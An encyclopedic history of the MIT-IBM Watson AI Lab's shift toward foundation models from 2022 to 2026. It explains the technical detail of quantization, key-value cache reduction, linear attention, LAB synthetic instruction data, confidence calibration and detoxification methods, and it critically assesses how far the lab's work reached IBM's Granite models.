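# The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and its turn to foundation models, 2022 to 2026

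## From the 2017 founding to the turn toward foundation models in 2023

The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab was a joint research laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and IBM in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The partners announced it in September 2017, and it ran under that name until April 2026, when the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab replaced it. Its early research covered most of artificial intelligence, from chip materials to the economics of automation. By 2023 its directors had made foundation models much more central to its work. These are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

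### Money, people and projects

IBM committed $240 million to the lab over ten years. Axios' *IBM has given $240 million for a new AI research lab* (2017) treated the sum as a donation to MIT and reported that talks had begun only that summer. The founding announcement, MIT CSAIL's *IBM and MIT to pursue joint research in artificial intelligence*, described it as an investment that would support scientists at both IBM and MIT. In MIT's *Reports to the President 2020–2021*, the lab's leaders put total spending for the academic year at $9.4 million, well below the commitment's average of $24 million a year. They gave no reason for the gap, but the cost of IBM's own researchers may account for much of it.

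The announcement named four research areas. The first, AI algorithms, aimed at systems that could handle more than one specialised task, keep learning, and work when data was scarce. The second, "physics of AI", covered new materials and devices for computing, the use of AI to characterise and improve quantum devices, and ways quantum computers could speed up machine learning. Quantum computing was therefore part of the lab's plans more than eight years before the successor lab made it a main subject. The third area applied AI to industries, mainly health care and cybersecurity, because IBM had its headquarters for both businesses at the same site. The fourth was about how the economic benefits of AI could reach a wider range of people, nations and firms. The partners also wanted MIT faculty and students to start companies from what they invented.

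MIT and IBM shared control at every level. Each supplied a director (Aude Oliva for MIT and David Cox for IBM) and a chair. As MIT described the process in 2021, experts from both sides reviewed every proposal, a steering committee with equal numbers from MIT and IBM advised on it, and the chairs made the final awards. Over four years the lab received more than 330 proposals and awarded 125 grants. Researchers from the two institutions led projects together, and the lab's application form still had separate lines for MIT and IBM investigators (MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, 2025).

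By 2021, seven other companies had paid to join, including Samsung, Wells Fargo and the medical-device maker Boston Scientific, bringing in another $30 million. According to its annual report for 2021–2022 (MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, 2022), the lab offered members licences to selected intellectual property, projects built around their own data, and help in recruiting students. One member wanted to automate visual inspection in its factories, but conventional methods would have required training a new model for each of hundreds of product lines, which would have cost more than the automation saved. Lab researchers found a way to adapt a model trained on one product line to another, which cut the data needed for the research prototype by 70%.

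That report describes the lab just before it turned to foundation models. The lab had more than 80 projects, and "foundation models" was one of more than twenty labels on a map of its themes. None of the eight projects it described at length was about building a large language model. One team was making artificial synapses that work by moving protons, and another was teaching algorithms when to hand a decision to a human.

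### The models that changed the agenda

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 as a free "research preview". It ran on a large language model, a foundation model trained to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This training needs no human labels because the correct next token is already in the text.

In a post on IBM's strategy, Cox (2023) explained why this mattered to businesses. Under older methods, a team had to collect and label data and build a new model for each task, so businesses automated only tasks with plenty of data and a high payoff. A foundation model has already learned from a vast amount of unlabelled data, so a user can adapt it with a few examples, or sometimes just by describing the task. The member with hundreds of product lines had run into the problem with the older methods.

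A multimodal model handles several kinds of data, such as images, audio and video alongside text. Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. In its October 2023 newsletter, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab (2023) cited IBM Research's point that inference can take up most of a model's working time, and that the cost rises accordingly. Faster hardware and smaller models both help reduce that cost.

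A model that only continues text may not do what its user asks. Alignment means making it follow instructions and behave as its developers and users intend. OpenAI (2022) described how it aligned ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model on them. Trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message. OpenAI used those rankings to build a second model that scores answers, and adjusted ChatGPT to favor answers with high scores.

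None of this guarantees factuality, which is how far a model's statements are true or supported by its sources. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and noted that this stage of training had no source of truth to check against. At the lab's 2023 showcase for member companies, its MIT co-chair, Dan Huttenlocher, suggested that large language models resemble lossy compression, because they reduce an enormous amount of text to something smaller and lose precision, according to the lab's write-up, *Creating space for the evolution of generative and trustworthy AI*. The loss helps them generalise and summarise, but also causes errors.

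### watsonx and the lab's share in it

On 9 May 2023 IBM (2023) announced watsonx, its commercial platform for building, running and governing AI models. Developers would train, adapt and deploy models in watsonx.ai and store the data in watsonx.data. The third part, watsonx.governance, would help companies document their models and detect bias or drift in the models' behaviour. IBM planned to release the first two parts in July and the third later in the year.

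IBM offered other developers' models on the platform and also built its own. Granite is its family of foundation models, most of which it has released with downloadable weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). The first two, presented in IBM's *Building AI for business* in September 2023, had 13 billion weights each. IBM deliberately kept them small enough for one to run on a single graphics processor with 32 gigabytes of memory. It trained them on a trillion tokens from the public internet, scientific writing, software code, legal opinions and financial documents.

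In its May 2023 newsletter, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab said that watsonx "leverages some Lab-supported research", such as work on fairness and a method for growing large models out of smaller ones. A month later, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab (2023) wrote that watsonx.ai "leverages work out of the Lab", without the qualifier "some".

The growth method, called LiGO (Linear Growth Operator), is the easier of the two to trace. It uses a small trained model as the starting point for a bigger one, instead of training the bigger one from scratch. According to Cox, it can cut the time, cost and carbon output of training by 40% to 70%. The spring newsletter of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab (2023) credits it to five lab researchers: Yoon Kim of MIT, and Rameswar Panda, Leonid Karlinsky, Rogerio Feris and Cox of IBM. In his own post, however, Cox presents LiGO as an invention of IBM Research, and IBM did not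 mention the lab in its launch announcement. Nor did Cox identify any watsonx model that IBM had trained this way. The link between the lab and watsonx is real, since the same people were involved in both, but in 2023 it consisted of a couple of named techniques. Larger claims, particularly about Granite, came later, as did the lab's work on quantization, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits.

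### The turn in the lab's programme

In its annual report for 2022–2023, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab stated that it had "pivoted to feature generative AI and foundation models more prominently" in its strategy. (Generative AI is the broader term, for models that produce text, images or other content.) In the report's opening message, directors Cox and Oliva wrote that they had put more of the lab's resources into these subjects.

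The lab chooses projects through calls for proposals, so a change in what it asks for is better evidence of a new direction than the word "pivoted", which is easy for any organisation to use. A less prominent passage describes an event for MIT and IBM researchers who might apply for funding. There the lab discussed that year's proposal process and "the marked shift" in it toward collaborative projects in foundation models, generative AI and applied machine learning.

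The lab's choice of featured projects also changed. Its report described eleven at length, and by a rough count four of them centred on foundation models or generative AI: local weather forecasting, multimodal models, cheaper and better aligned language models, and the design of mechanical systems. A year earlier, none of the eight featured projects did. Since the lab chose which projects to feature, the change reflects what it wanted to be known for at least as much as how it spent its money.

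Judging by the order of events, either ChatGPT or watsonx could have caused the turn. Cox and Oliva wrote that AI had entered "the zeitgeist" over the previous year, almost certainly referring to ChatGPT and its rivals, but Cox was also IBM's vice president for AI models and needed models for watsonx. They also wrote that the lab had been ready, and the evidence partly supports this. The 2021–2022 project map already had entries for teaching foundation models about three-dimensional space and for "grounded" foundation models. In January 2023 the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab (2023) reported on FETA, a benchmark that tests how well foundation models read technical documents such as car manuals. But the same newsletter gave equal room to computer memory that uses the spin of electrons, and to a method for searching a database without revealing the query. The lab had begun working on foundation models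 before ChatGPT but had not yet built a programme around them.

The change is visible in the Moments in Time project, which appears in both annual reports. In 2021–2022 its researchers were trying to reduce the computation needed for video recognition. Much of a video clip is redundant, so they looked for frames that a model could skip while still recognising the action.

A year later Oliva, Feris and Karlinsky presented it as work on multimodal foundation models. The first, broad stage of training such models, called pre-training, usually uses huge collections of real images and video, which raises problems of privacy, usage rights and bias. The team pre-trained video models entirely on synthetic data instead. It also used synthetic data to improve on existing models' ability to recognize the attributes of objects in a picture and the relations between them, which was weaker than their ability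 to find the objects. According to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, the synthetic video work closed the gap with real data, and the other work reached the best results so far on standard datasets. The annual report contains no scores for either.

The team also built a system that turns multimodal data from sports videos into fluent commentary, using a watsonx large language model that IBM had trained. IBM (2023) announced in June that generative AI from watsonx would supply commentary for every highlights package at that summer's Wimbledon, and fans could turn on a spoken version from IBM. The system illustrates the lab's turn to foundation models, since it combined a long-running MIT-IBM video project with an IBM language model and publicly showcased an IBM product within two months of that product's launch. It proves rather little scientifically, because neither the lab's report nor IBM's announcement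 includes a measure of how accurate the commentary was.

### What carried on

Most of the projects in the 2022–2023 report still did not focus on foundation models. Caroline Uhler and Devavrat Shah of MIT, with three IBM colleagues, worked on causal inference, the study of what causes what. They started from a limitation of the techniques behind foundation models, which learn correlations and so can fail when somebody intervenes, for example by giving a patient a new drug. Researchers could not test every intervention, because doses vary continuously and drugs combine in too many ways. The team wanted networks that could recover cause and effect from limited data and predict the outcomes of untried treatments. By October, Uhler's group had a method for choosing which genes to alter to push a cell into a desired state.

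Neuro-symbolic work, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, also continued. Una-May O'Reilly of MIT and Masataro Asai of IBM were using this approach to build an agent that plans a cyberattack as a human intruder would, so that defenders could practise against it. In chip design, a team under Anantha Chandrakasan, who co-chaired the lab from its founding, was training models to help move circuits from 10-nanometre to 2-nanometre manufacturing.

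Some projects, though, combined old and new work. Irene Terpstra, a master's student on the chip team, used a pre-trained language model geared toward NGspice, a language for describing circuits, to suggest changes to a design. A second model then tested the suggestions in a simulator. The project could be classed as either chip design or foundation-model research, and a count of projects by theme will miss cases like it.

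The lab also worked on member companies' ordinary business problems. Its leading case study for the year was a supply-chain forecasting tool that improved near-term forecasts by 5 to 10 percentage points in a pilot. The lab predicted savings of more than $20 million a year if the member adopted it in full. The tool used a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, but it predicted demand rather than generating text.

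At the showcase that spring, the lab's leaders had discussed what a university partnership could contribute when the biggest models were driving progress. Huttenlocher thought that competing with industry made no sense, and that academics should work on scientific discovery, on smaller models and on making large ones more efficient. Cox doubted that the world had enough energy for generative models to keep growing as they had, and pointed to small models that beat larger ones because they had better data and training. In the annual report, Cox and Oliva then wrote that generative AI and foundation models, together with their effects on many other fields, would stay "at the forefront" of the lab's research "in the coming years".

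## Cheaper language models and the route into Granite, 2023 to 2024

Much of the lab's work on language models in these years aimed to reduce the resources needed to run them. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so the weights of a model with 8 billion of them take up 16 GB of memory. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits each reduces this to 4 GB, plus a little for scaling factors (about 0.1 GB if every group of 128 weights has its own 16-bit factor). A laptop graphics card with 8 GB of memory can hold only the smaller version.

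The smaller version also runs faster. To write each new token, the processor has to fetch all the weights from memory, and the fetching takes longer than the arithmetic. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, timed a model with 7 billion weights on an Nvidia desktop card. The model took 10 milliseconds to process a 200-token prompt in one go, but 310 milliseconds to write 20 tokens one after another.

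### Rounding around outliers

Quantization rounds each number to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced levels. The largest number sets the spacing, so one outlier reduces the precision of all the ordinary values. With N bits, the step between levels is max|X| / (2^(N−1) − 1). If N is 8 and the largest value is 100, the step is 0.79, and everything between −1 and 1 rounds to −0.79, 0 or 0.79.

Large language models have outliers of this size. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022) explain in *SmoothQuant* that the weights are fairly even in size, but some activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text, are about 100 times larger than most of the others. When the team simply rounded the weights and activations of OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, to 8 bits, the model's average score on seven tests fell from 66.9% to 35.5%.

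The outliers stay in the same few channels, meaning the same positions in the list of numbers that represents each token. A separate step for each activation channel would solve the problem, but the fast integer arithmetic on graphics processors cannot accommodate one. SmoothQuant therefore shifts some of the difficulty onto the weights. It divides each activation channel j by a factor s and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor, which leaves their product unchanged:

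s = max|Xⱼ|^α / max|Wⱼ|^(1−α)

The setting α controls how much of the rounding difficulty moves from the activations to the weights, and 0.5 suited most models. At 0.5, a channel whose largest activation is 100 and whose largest weight is 1 gets a factor of 10, so both maximums become 10. If no other channel goes above 1, the activation step shrinks to 0.079, and the values between −1 and 1 get 27 levels instead of three. The weights become harder to round, but they could tolerate some loss of precision. Developers calculate the factors in advance from sample text and usually fold them into the preceding layer, so the rescaling adds almost no computation at run time.

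OPT-175B scored 66.8% with SmoothQuant. An earlier method, LLM.int8(), had also preserved accuracy by keeping the outliers at 16 bits, but it usually ran slower than the original model. SmoothQuant ran up to 1.56 times faster and roughly halved memory use. A model with 530 billion weights ran at about the same speed on eight graphics processors instead of sixteen.

AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) leaves the activations at 16 bits and compresses the weights further, to 4 or even 3 bits. Lin and colleagues found that up to about 1% of the weights matter far more than the rest. These weights multiply large activations but are not necessarily large themselves. The team tested this on a model with 6.7 billion weights, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text. Perplexity was 10.86 at 16 bits and 23.54 after rounding all the weights to 3 bits. Keeping 1% of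 the channels at 16 bits reduced it to 11.39 when the team chose them by the size of their activations, but only to 22.37 when it chose them by the size of their weights.

Hardware handles a mixture of 16-bit and 3-bit numbers badly, so AWQ instead protects the important weights by multiplying them by a factor before rounding and dividing their inputs by the same factor. The rounding error averages a quarter of a step, whatever the number's size, and the step usually stays the same because another weight in the group sets it. The division therefore shrinks the error. Doubling the important weights cut perplexity from 23.54 to 11.92. Quadrupling them gave a slightly worse 12.36, because the enlarged weights more often set the step and made rounding coarser for the others in their group. AWQ searches for the scaling that best balances these two effects in each layer, which brought perplexity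 down to 11.39, as good as the mixed version.

AWQ improves on plain rounding less at 4 bits than at 3. Meta's Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.47 at 16 bits. At 4 bits, its perplexity was 5.60 with AWQ and 5.73 with plain rounding in groups of 128. At 3 bits, the figures were 6.24 and 6.66. Most of the saving in the 8-billion-weight example is therefore available without AWQ. The team also wrote TinyChat, a program that runs the compressed models, and measured it at more than three times the speed of a standard 16-bit implementation. Part of that speedup came from more efficient code rather than smaller weights.

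AWQ works on finished models, so anybody can apply it to another company's model, and many have. Lin and colleagues list Nvidia, Google, Amazon and the open-source project vLLM among those that adopted it in their software. *On-Device Qwen2.5* (2025) describes using it to fit a model from Alibaba's Qwen family onto a small board with little memory bandwidth, and *Is Quantization a Deal-breaker?* (2025) uses it in a study of compressed coding models.

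### Shrinking the key-value cache

Smaller weights do not shrink the key-value cache, the other large item in memory. For every token, each layer of a transformer computes a key and a value. When the model writes a new token, it compares that token's query with all the earlier keys and uses the results to take a weighted average of the values. The cache stores the keys and values so that the model does not have to recompute them, and it grows with every token.

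An obvious way to save memory is to cache only the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, showed that this fails as soon as the first tokens drop out of the cache. On a long book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it cached the latest 1,024 tokens, compared with 5.40 when it cached the first four and the latest 1,020.

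Replacing the first tokens with line breaks worked almost as well (5.60), so their importance does not come from their meaning. It comes from softmax, the function that turns comparisons into weights, which forces the weights to add up to one. When nothing in the text is relevant, the model still has to put its attention somewhere, and it learns to put it on the first tokens, which are available to all later ones. Xiao and colleagues called these tokens attention sinks. Without them, the remaining weights grow and the calculation goes wrong.

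Their method, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens and a moving window of recent ones in the cache. It numbers the tokens by their place in the cache instead of in the original text, so positions never go beyond the range used in training. Several models ran stably over 4 million tokens. The method was up to 22.2 times faster than rebuilding the cache for every new token, the only alternative of acceptable quality. Nvidia, Intel and Hugging Face added it to their software.

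The lab's 2023–2024 annual report correctly describes StreamingLLM as allowing long conversations with fixed memory, meaning the computer's memory. The model keeps only the first four tokens and a window of recent ones, so a chatbot could run all day and be unable to answer a question about the morning's conversation.

Cross-layer attention keeps every token but stores fewer copies of the keys and values. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own cache. In *Reducing Transformer Key-Value Cache Size with Cross-Layer Attention*, Brandon, Mishra and colleagues (2024) let neighbouring layers share one. The first layer of a pair computes keys and values, and the second reuses them with its own queries. They combined this with multi-query attention, an older design in which all the parallel attention units ("heads") within a layer share one set of keys and values.

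In a model with a billion weights, a standard cache took 163,840 bytes per token. Multi-query attention cut this to 10,240, and adding cross-layer sharing cut it to 5,120, so most of the saving came from multi-query attention, the older idea. When the team carefully tuned the models with and without sharing, sharing raised perplexity only from 12.39 to 12.43. Sharing one cache among three or four layers gave a worse trade-off between memory and perplexity than sharing it between two. At 3 billion weights, the model with sharing had substantially lower perplexity than the same design without it in one set of experiments (9.34 against 9.52), but slightly higher perplexity in another, measured on different text (12.99 against 12.94).

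A developer has to train a model with this design from the start. The design saves storage, but each layer must still read the shared cache separately. Brandon and colleagues left tests of speed in large, long-context models to others. In a passage that appears to describe this work, the annual report says that memory use was halved and pre-training speed doubled. The paper supports the first claim but gives no evidence for the second, and it says the design only slightly reduces the computation in training.

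Other groups soon developed variations on the idea. *A Survey on Large Language Model Acceleration based on KV Cache Management* (2024) lists several, including one that both shares the cache between layers and quantizes it.

### Attention without the square

The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the text's length, because each token is compared with every token before it. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million comparisons in each attention head, and one of 10,000 needs about 50 million.

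Linear attention avoids this by leaving out the exponential inside softmax. What remains is plain multiplication, which the model can do in a different order. Instead of comparing a query with each key and then combining the values, it can first combine all the keys and values into one table of numbers, S, and apply the query to that. Each new token only updates the table:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜᵀvₜ, and the output is oₜ = qₜSₜ

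Here k, v and q are the key, value and query. The form is recurrent because each state depends only on the previous state and the current token. The table never grows, so the hundred-thousandth token takes the same amount of computation as the tenth.

Everything the model remembers has to fit in that table, however, and in this simple version nothing ever leaves it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training*, added a gate, G, which multiplies each entry of the old table by a number between 0 and 1 before the update:

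Sₜ = Gₜ ⊙ Sₜ₋₁ + kₜᵀvₜ

The gate depends on the current token, so the model can learn when to forget. Earlier versions had faded everything at one constant rate.

The other obstacle was training, because a strict recurrence processes one token after another and so can't use a graphics processor's ability to do thousands of operations at once. Yang and colleagues cut the text into chunks, calculated in parallel within each chunk, and passed only the table from one chunk to the next. They also reduced the data moved between the chip's fast and slow memory. As a standalone layer, their basic linear attention ran faster than FlashAttention-2, a highly optimised version of ordinary attention, even on sequences as short as about 1,000 tokens.

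The models, with 340 million and 1.3 billion weights, performed competitively with a transformer of the Llama design. A model trained on texts of 2,000 tokens could handle texts of more than 20,000 without a significant rise in perplexity. However, these models are small, and a fixed table may lose the exact detail a user wants from a long document.

Later model designs reflect that weakness. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 model releases from 14 families and found a growing number of hybrids, which use different kinds of attention in different layers. The best open models still keep a way to look up individual tokens. The survey also describes reuse between layers as an emerging trend. Both findings are consistent with the lab's research, but neither shows that a particular company took its design from the lab.

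### LAB: instructions from a teacher model

Alignment takes many examples of instructions with good answers. Developers had either paid people to write them, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT, or generated them with strong commercial models such as GPT-4, whose terms of use typically forbid using their output to improve other models. In *LAB* (Large-scale Alignment for chatBots), Sudalairaj, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to generate such examples with openly available models. InstructLab, an open-source tool for generating training data and aligning models, uses this method.

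LAB begins with a taxonomy, a tree of things the model should learn. Separate branches cover knowledge, such as finance or statistics; foundational skills, such as mathematics and coding; and tasks that combine the two, such as writing a company email about last quarter's results. To add a task, a person creates a new leaf and writes one to three examples.

A teacher model then generates more examples. For each leaf, it writes new questions, discards the unsuitable ones, answers the rest, and grades its answers from 1 to 3. Earlier methods showed the teacher a random mixture of examples, so it tended to produce more of what it already did best. Working leaf by leaf makes it cover the rarer tasks too. For specialised knowledge, the teacher also receives a document and must base its questions and answers on it, so a company could teach a model about a product that was not in the teacher's training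 data.

The student model trains in phases, first on short knowledge answers, then on longer ones along with the foundational skills, and last on the combined tasks. Training on new material can erase what a model learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, so the later phases mix in data from the earlier ones.

The team generated 1.2 million examples with Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, and used them to train two students:

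| Student model | Training | MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | MMLU (exam questions, %) | GSM8K (school mathematics, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | LAB | 7.23 | 58.89 | 40.11 |
| Llama-2-13B | WizardLM, with GPT-4 as teacher | 7.20 | 54.83 | 43.75 |
| Llama-2-13B | Orca-2, with GPT-4 as teacher | 6.15 | 60.37 | 48.22 |
| Mistral-7B | LAB | 7.66 | 64.88 | 44.58 |
| Mistral-7B | Zephyr, with GPT-4 as teacher | 7.34 | 61.07 | 34.04 |

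These are good results for a weaker and much cheaper teacher, but the larger student led only very slightly in conversation and scored below both rivals in mathematics. The team also used MMLU and MT-Bench to choose which version of each student to keep during training, which probably inflated the students' scores on those two tests. Because only finished models were compared, the effect of the taxonomy can't be separated from that of the phased training.

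The 2023–2024 annual report describes lab teams using InstructLab. IBM's announcement of its current language models, Granite 4.2, describes heavy use of synthetic data but does not mention InstructLab or LAB.

### How much of this reached Granite

In the opening message of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Annual Report* for 2023–2024, Cox and Oliva write that "a significant portion of the Lab's portfolio has translated into improvements" for Granite and watsonx applications. A later chapter, "Watsonx Impact", says more cautiously that a significant portion of the portfolio "aims to" advance language models and that researchers "are incorporating" many of the results into Granite. The report does not say how large the portion is or which improvements went into which Granite version.

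The papers show how much the lab contributed to each method, and it varies a good deal:

| Method | The lab's part in the paper | Connection to IBM's products, according to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothQuant | One of several funders | Cheaper running of models like those in watsonx |
| AWQ | One author with a lab affiliation | With TinyChat, cheaper conversion of old Cobol programs into Java by a Granite code model |
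| StreamingLLM | One of three funders | No specific Granite model |
| Cross-layer attention | Two of five authors | Long business documents in watsonx |
| Gated linear attention | Two of five authors | No specific Granite model |
| LAB | Joint byline with IBM Research | Use of InstructLab by lab teams |

The annual report credits SmoothQuant and AWQ to a team led by Song Han of MIT and Chuang Gan. AWQ lists Gan as an author affiliated with the lab and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. He is not an author of SmoothQuant, whose authors all worked at MIT or Nvidia.

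LAB has the best-documented link to IBM. Cox, IBM's vice president for AI models, co-wrote the paper, so the method's developers were close to the people who decided how to train Granite. But the published experiments used models from Meta and Mistral. The Cobol converter is the only efficiency method with a named use of a Granite model, and the lab gives no figure for the saving.

IBM's documents for Granite 4.2, released in August 2026, give little evidence of the lab's role. IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* credits the Granite team and IBM Research but does not mention the lab. According to the hosting company Vultr, the largest model is a transformer with grouped-query attention, which was developed outside the lab and is a less extreme variant of multi-query attention. IBM's official download page, *Granite 4.2 Language Models*, offers 8-bit and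 4-bit versions. Their labels give the number formats but not the method IBM used to round the weights, so IBM could have used AWQ or SmoothQuant.

The directors' claim may well be true. IBM employees worked on several of these projects and could easily have carried the results into Granite. But the evidence that this work improved any particular Granite language model comes mostly from the lab's own statements.

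The problems the lab worked on remain. Granite 4.2 comes in sizes of about 3, 8 and 30 billion weights, and IBM's *Granite 4.2* documentation lists a context of 128,000 tokens for all three, which the largest can extend to 512,000. Vultr's description of the largest model suggests a cache of about 34 GB for a single text of 128,000 tokens, assuming 16-bit numbers and a separate cache in every layer. Its weights would take only about 15 GB at 4 bits each.

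The models can reason step by step before answering. IBM has released them under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. IBM trained them with example answers and then with several rounds of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks such as mathematics, coding and using software tools. The training data included a trillion tokens of synthetic code. In IBM's own tests, the 8-billion-weight model came close to the largest on competition mathematics (86.7% against 89.2%) but fell further behind at fixing real software bugs (47.7% against 57.0%).

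### The priorities for the following years

In 2024, Cox and Oliva named four priorities for the lab: expanding its business solutions, aligning its innovations with human values, promoting open-source research and making AI "a driving force ...".

The business work still went well beyond language models. For one member, the lab developed a way to measure blood vessels in ultrasound images so that doctors could choose the right size of stent. The method measured diameter to within half a millimetre in 84% of normal frames. The report gives less detail about what "human values" meant in practice. The closest examples are work on adapting language models to individual preferences and a project to teach people when to rely on an AI assistant and when to ignore it.

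Open-source research also had a commercial side. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab planned to start an internship programme in 2025, and its directors hoped it would get IBM's open models and tools "into the classroom".

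## Reliable answers and multimodal models, 2024 to 2026

Much of the lab's alignment and safety research in these years dealt with everyday failures of models that people were already using, such as being far too confident in a wrong answer, writing something abusive, or misreading a chart. The researchers treated these as errors to measure and reduce. The methods described here do not address whether a model might deliberately deceive people or seek power.

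### Calibrating confidence without an answer key

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model is 70% confident in each of 100 answers, about 70 of them are correct. Models are often well calibrated after their first, broad training, but later training to follow instructions tends to worsen their calibration, as Shen, Das and colleagues point out in *Thermometer* (2024).

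The standard repair is temperature scaling. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides all the scores, z, by a single number T:

confidence = softmax(z / T)

Suppose a question has two possible answers with scores of 2 and 0. At T = 1, the model's confidence in the first answer is e² / (e² + 1), or 88%. At T = 2, the scores become 1 and 0, and confidence falls to 73%. The first answer still has the higher score, so the model's accuracy doesn't change.

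Developers normally choose the temperature T by testing the model on questions with known answers, but they often lack such answers for a new task. Thermometer instead predicts T with a small neural network, which produces a temperature from the language model's internal representation of each question. T is the average of these temperatures over the task's questions. Developers train the network once, on other tasks that have known answers, and running it slows the language model by about 0.5%.

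Shen and colleagues tested Thermometer on the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam, leaving out each subject in turn for testing and training on the other 56. They sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, the average gap was 26 percentage points without correction and 7.8 with Thermometer. Choosing the temperature T with the tested subject's own answers, which Thermometer did not use, gave 6.2.

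A much simpler method, one fixed temperature tuned on the other 56 subjects, also did fairly well, cutting the gap to 11.9 points. On BIG-bench, a more varied set of tasks, the fixed temperature and Thermometer were too close to separate for this model. They were also close when the model wrote its own answers, where the fixed temperature cut the gap from 12.7 points to 7.1 and Thermometer cut it to 6.5. For that test, the team asked the model whether its answer was correct and calibrated its confidence in the "yes" or "no" it gave. An answer counted as correct if its wording was close enough to a reference answer, which is a rough standard.

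Thermometer is most useful when labelled answers are scarce, since ordinary temperature scaling matched it once about 30 were available. A Thermometer network trained on the 7-billion-weight model also improved the calibration of the 13- and 70-billion-weight versions.

In its 2023–2024 annual report, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab wrote that Maohao Shen, then a PhD student interning there, had developed "a universal calibration method" and that IBM had used it in developing foundation models. The method is almost certainly Thermometer, since Shen is the paper's lead author and its subtitle is "Towards Universal Calibration for Large Language Models". The lab did not name the IBM models or say how much the method helped.

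### Steering away from toxic text

In *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to make a model less abusive without retraining it, which is expensive, or having a second model score its words as it writes, which is slow. Ching-Yun Ko had interned at the lab before joining IBM, and the lab partly funded the work.

The method, self-disciplined autoregressive sampling (SASA), relies on the fact that a language model's internal representations already distinguish toxic text from harmless text fairly well. The team ran 2 million online comments, which people had rated for toxicity, through the model and recorded its representation of each. The roughly 1.4 million comments rated exactly zero counted as harmless, and the rest as toxic. The team then calculated a flat boundary between the two groups from their averages and spread, using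 a formula rather than a round of training.

When the model is about to write a token, SASA works out where each likely candidate would put the text relative to the boundary. The distance, m, is positive on the harmless side and negative on the toxic side. SASA then adjusts the model's scores before it picks a token:

p = softmax(z + β · softmax(m))

The setting β controls the strength of the push. Ko and colleagues proved that, for any β, this formula best balances moving away from the toxic side with staying close to the model's original probabilities.

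They tested Llama-2-7B on the openings of sentences, some ordinary and some chosen because they tend to lead to abusive text. The model wrote 25 continuations of each, up to 20 tokens long, and the automatic tool Perspective scored them for toxicity from 0 to 1. They compared their method mainly with RAD, which uses a separate scoring model. They measured fluency as perplexity under the larger Llama-2-70B, where lower is better. The table shows each method at its strongest setting.

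| Prompts | Method | Worst toxicity score in 25, on average | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0.323 | 19.0% | 5.14 |
| Ordinary | RAD | 0.143 | 2.7% | 6.41 |
| Ordinary | SASA | 0.101 | 2.1% | 7.59 |
| Provocative | None | 0.870 | 97.4% | 5.28 |
| Provocative | RAD | 0.481 | 49.9% | 7.33 |
| Provocative | SASA | 0.426 | 44.7% | 7.20 |

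SASA's perplexity was 48% above the original model's on ordinary prompts and 36% above on provocative ones. On ordinary prompts, RAD offered a better trade-off between toxicity and perplexity over most of its range, because SASA's perplexity was 7.34 at the toxicity that RAD reached with 6.41. However, SASA could reduce toxicity further and was faster. Generating the text took 2.9 hours with no intervention, 3.1 with SASA and 5.6 with RAD, though the team had not optimised either method for speed.

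Stronger detoxification makes the text much less fluent. When the team combined SASA with a ban on 403 words, the average worst toxicity score on provocative prompts fell to 0.178, but perplexity rose to 19.66.

SASA worked better on a model that had already been aligned. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of provocative prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation dropped from 89% to 17%. Ko and colleagues suggest that alignment makes the internal representations more informative about toxicity.

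All these figures depend on one automatic toxicity scorer, Perspective. It comes from Jigsaw, a Google unit whose name is also on the dataset of rated comments, so SASA may partly be learning Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Other researchers have since taken up the general approach. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), which cites SASA, also uses a model's own ability to detect toxicity instead of an outside model.

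### More computation for harder problems

A model can often solve a hard problem if it tries many times and something picks out the best attempt. The number of attempts is usually fixed, which wastes computation on easy problems. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) sets the number according to the chance of success. Two of the five authors, Kristjan Greenewald and Hao Wang, worked at the lab, and Navid Azizan of MIT was the senior author. The lab was one of four funders. Greenewald, Wang and Azizan had led a lab project in 2023–2024 on distinguishing a model's uncertainty about facts from variation in its wording.

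If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a probability C of at least one success is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

For a 99% chance of success, a problem with p = 0.9 needs 2 attempts, one with p = 0.5 needs 7, and one with p = 0.1 needs 44.

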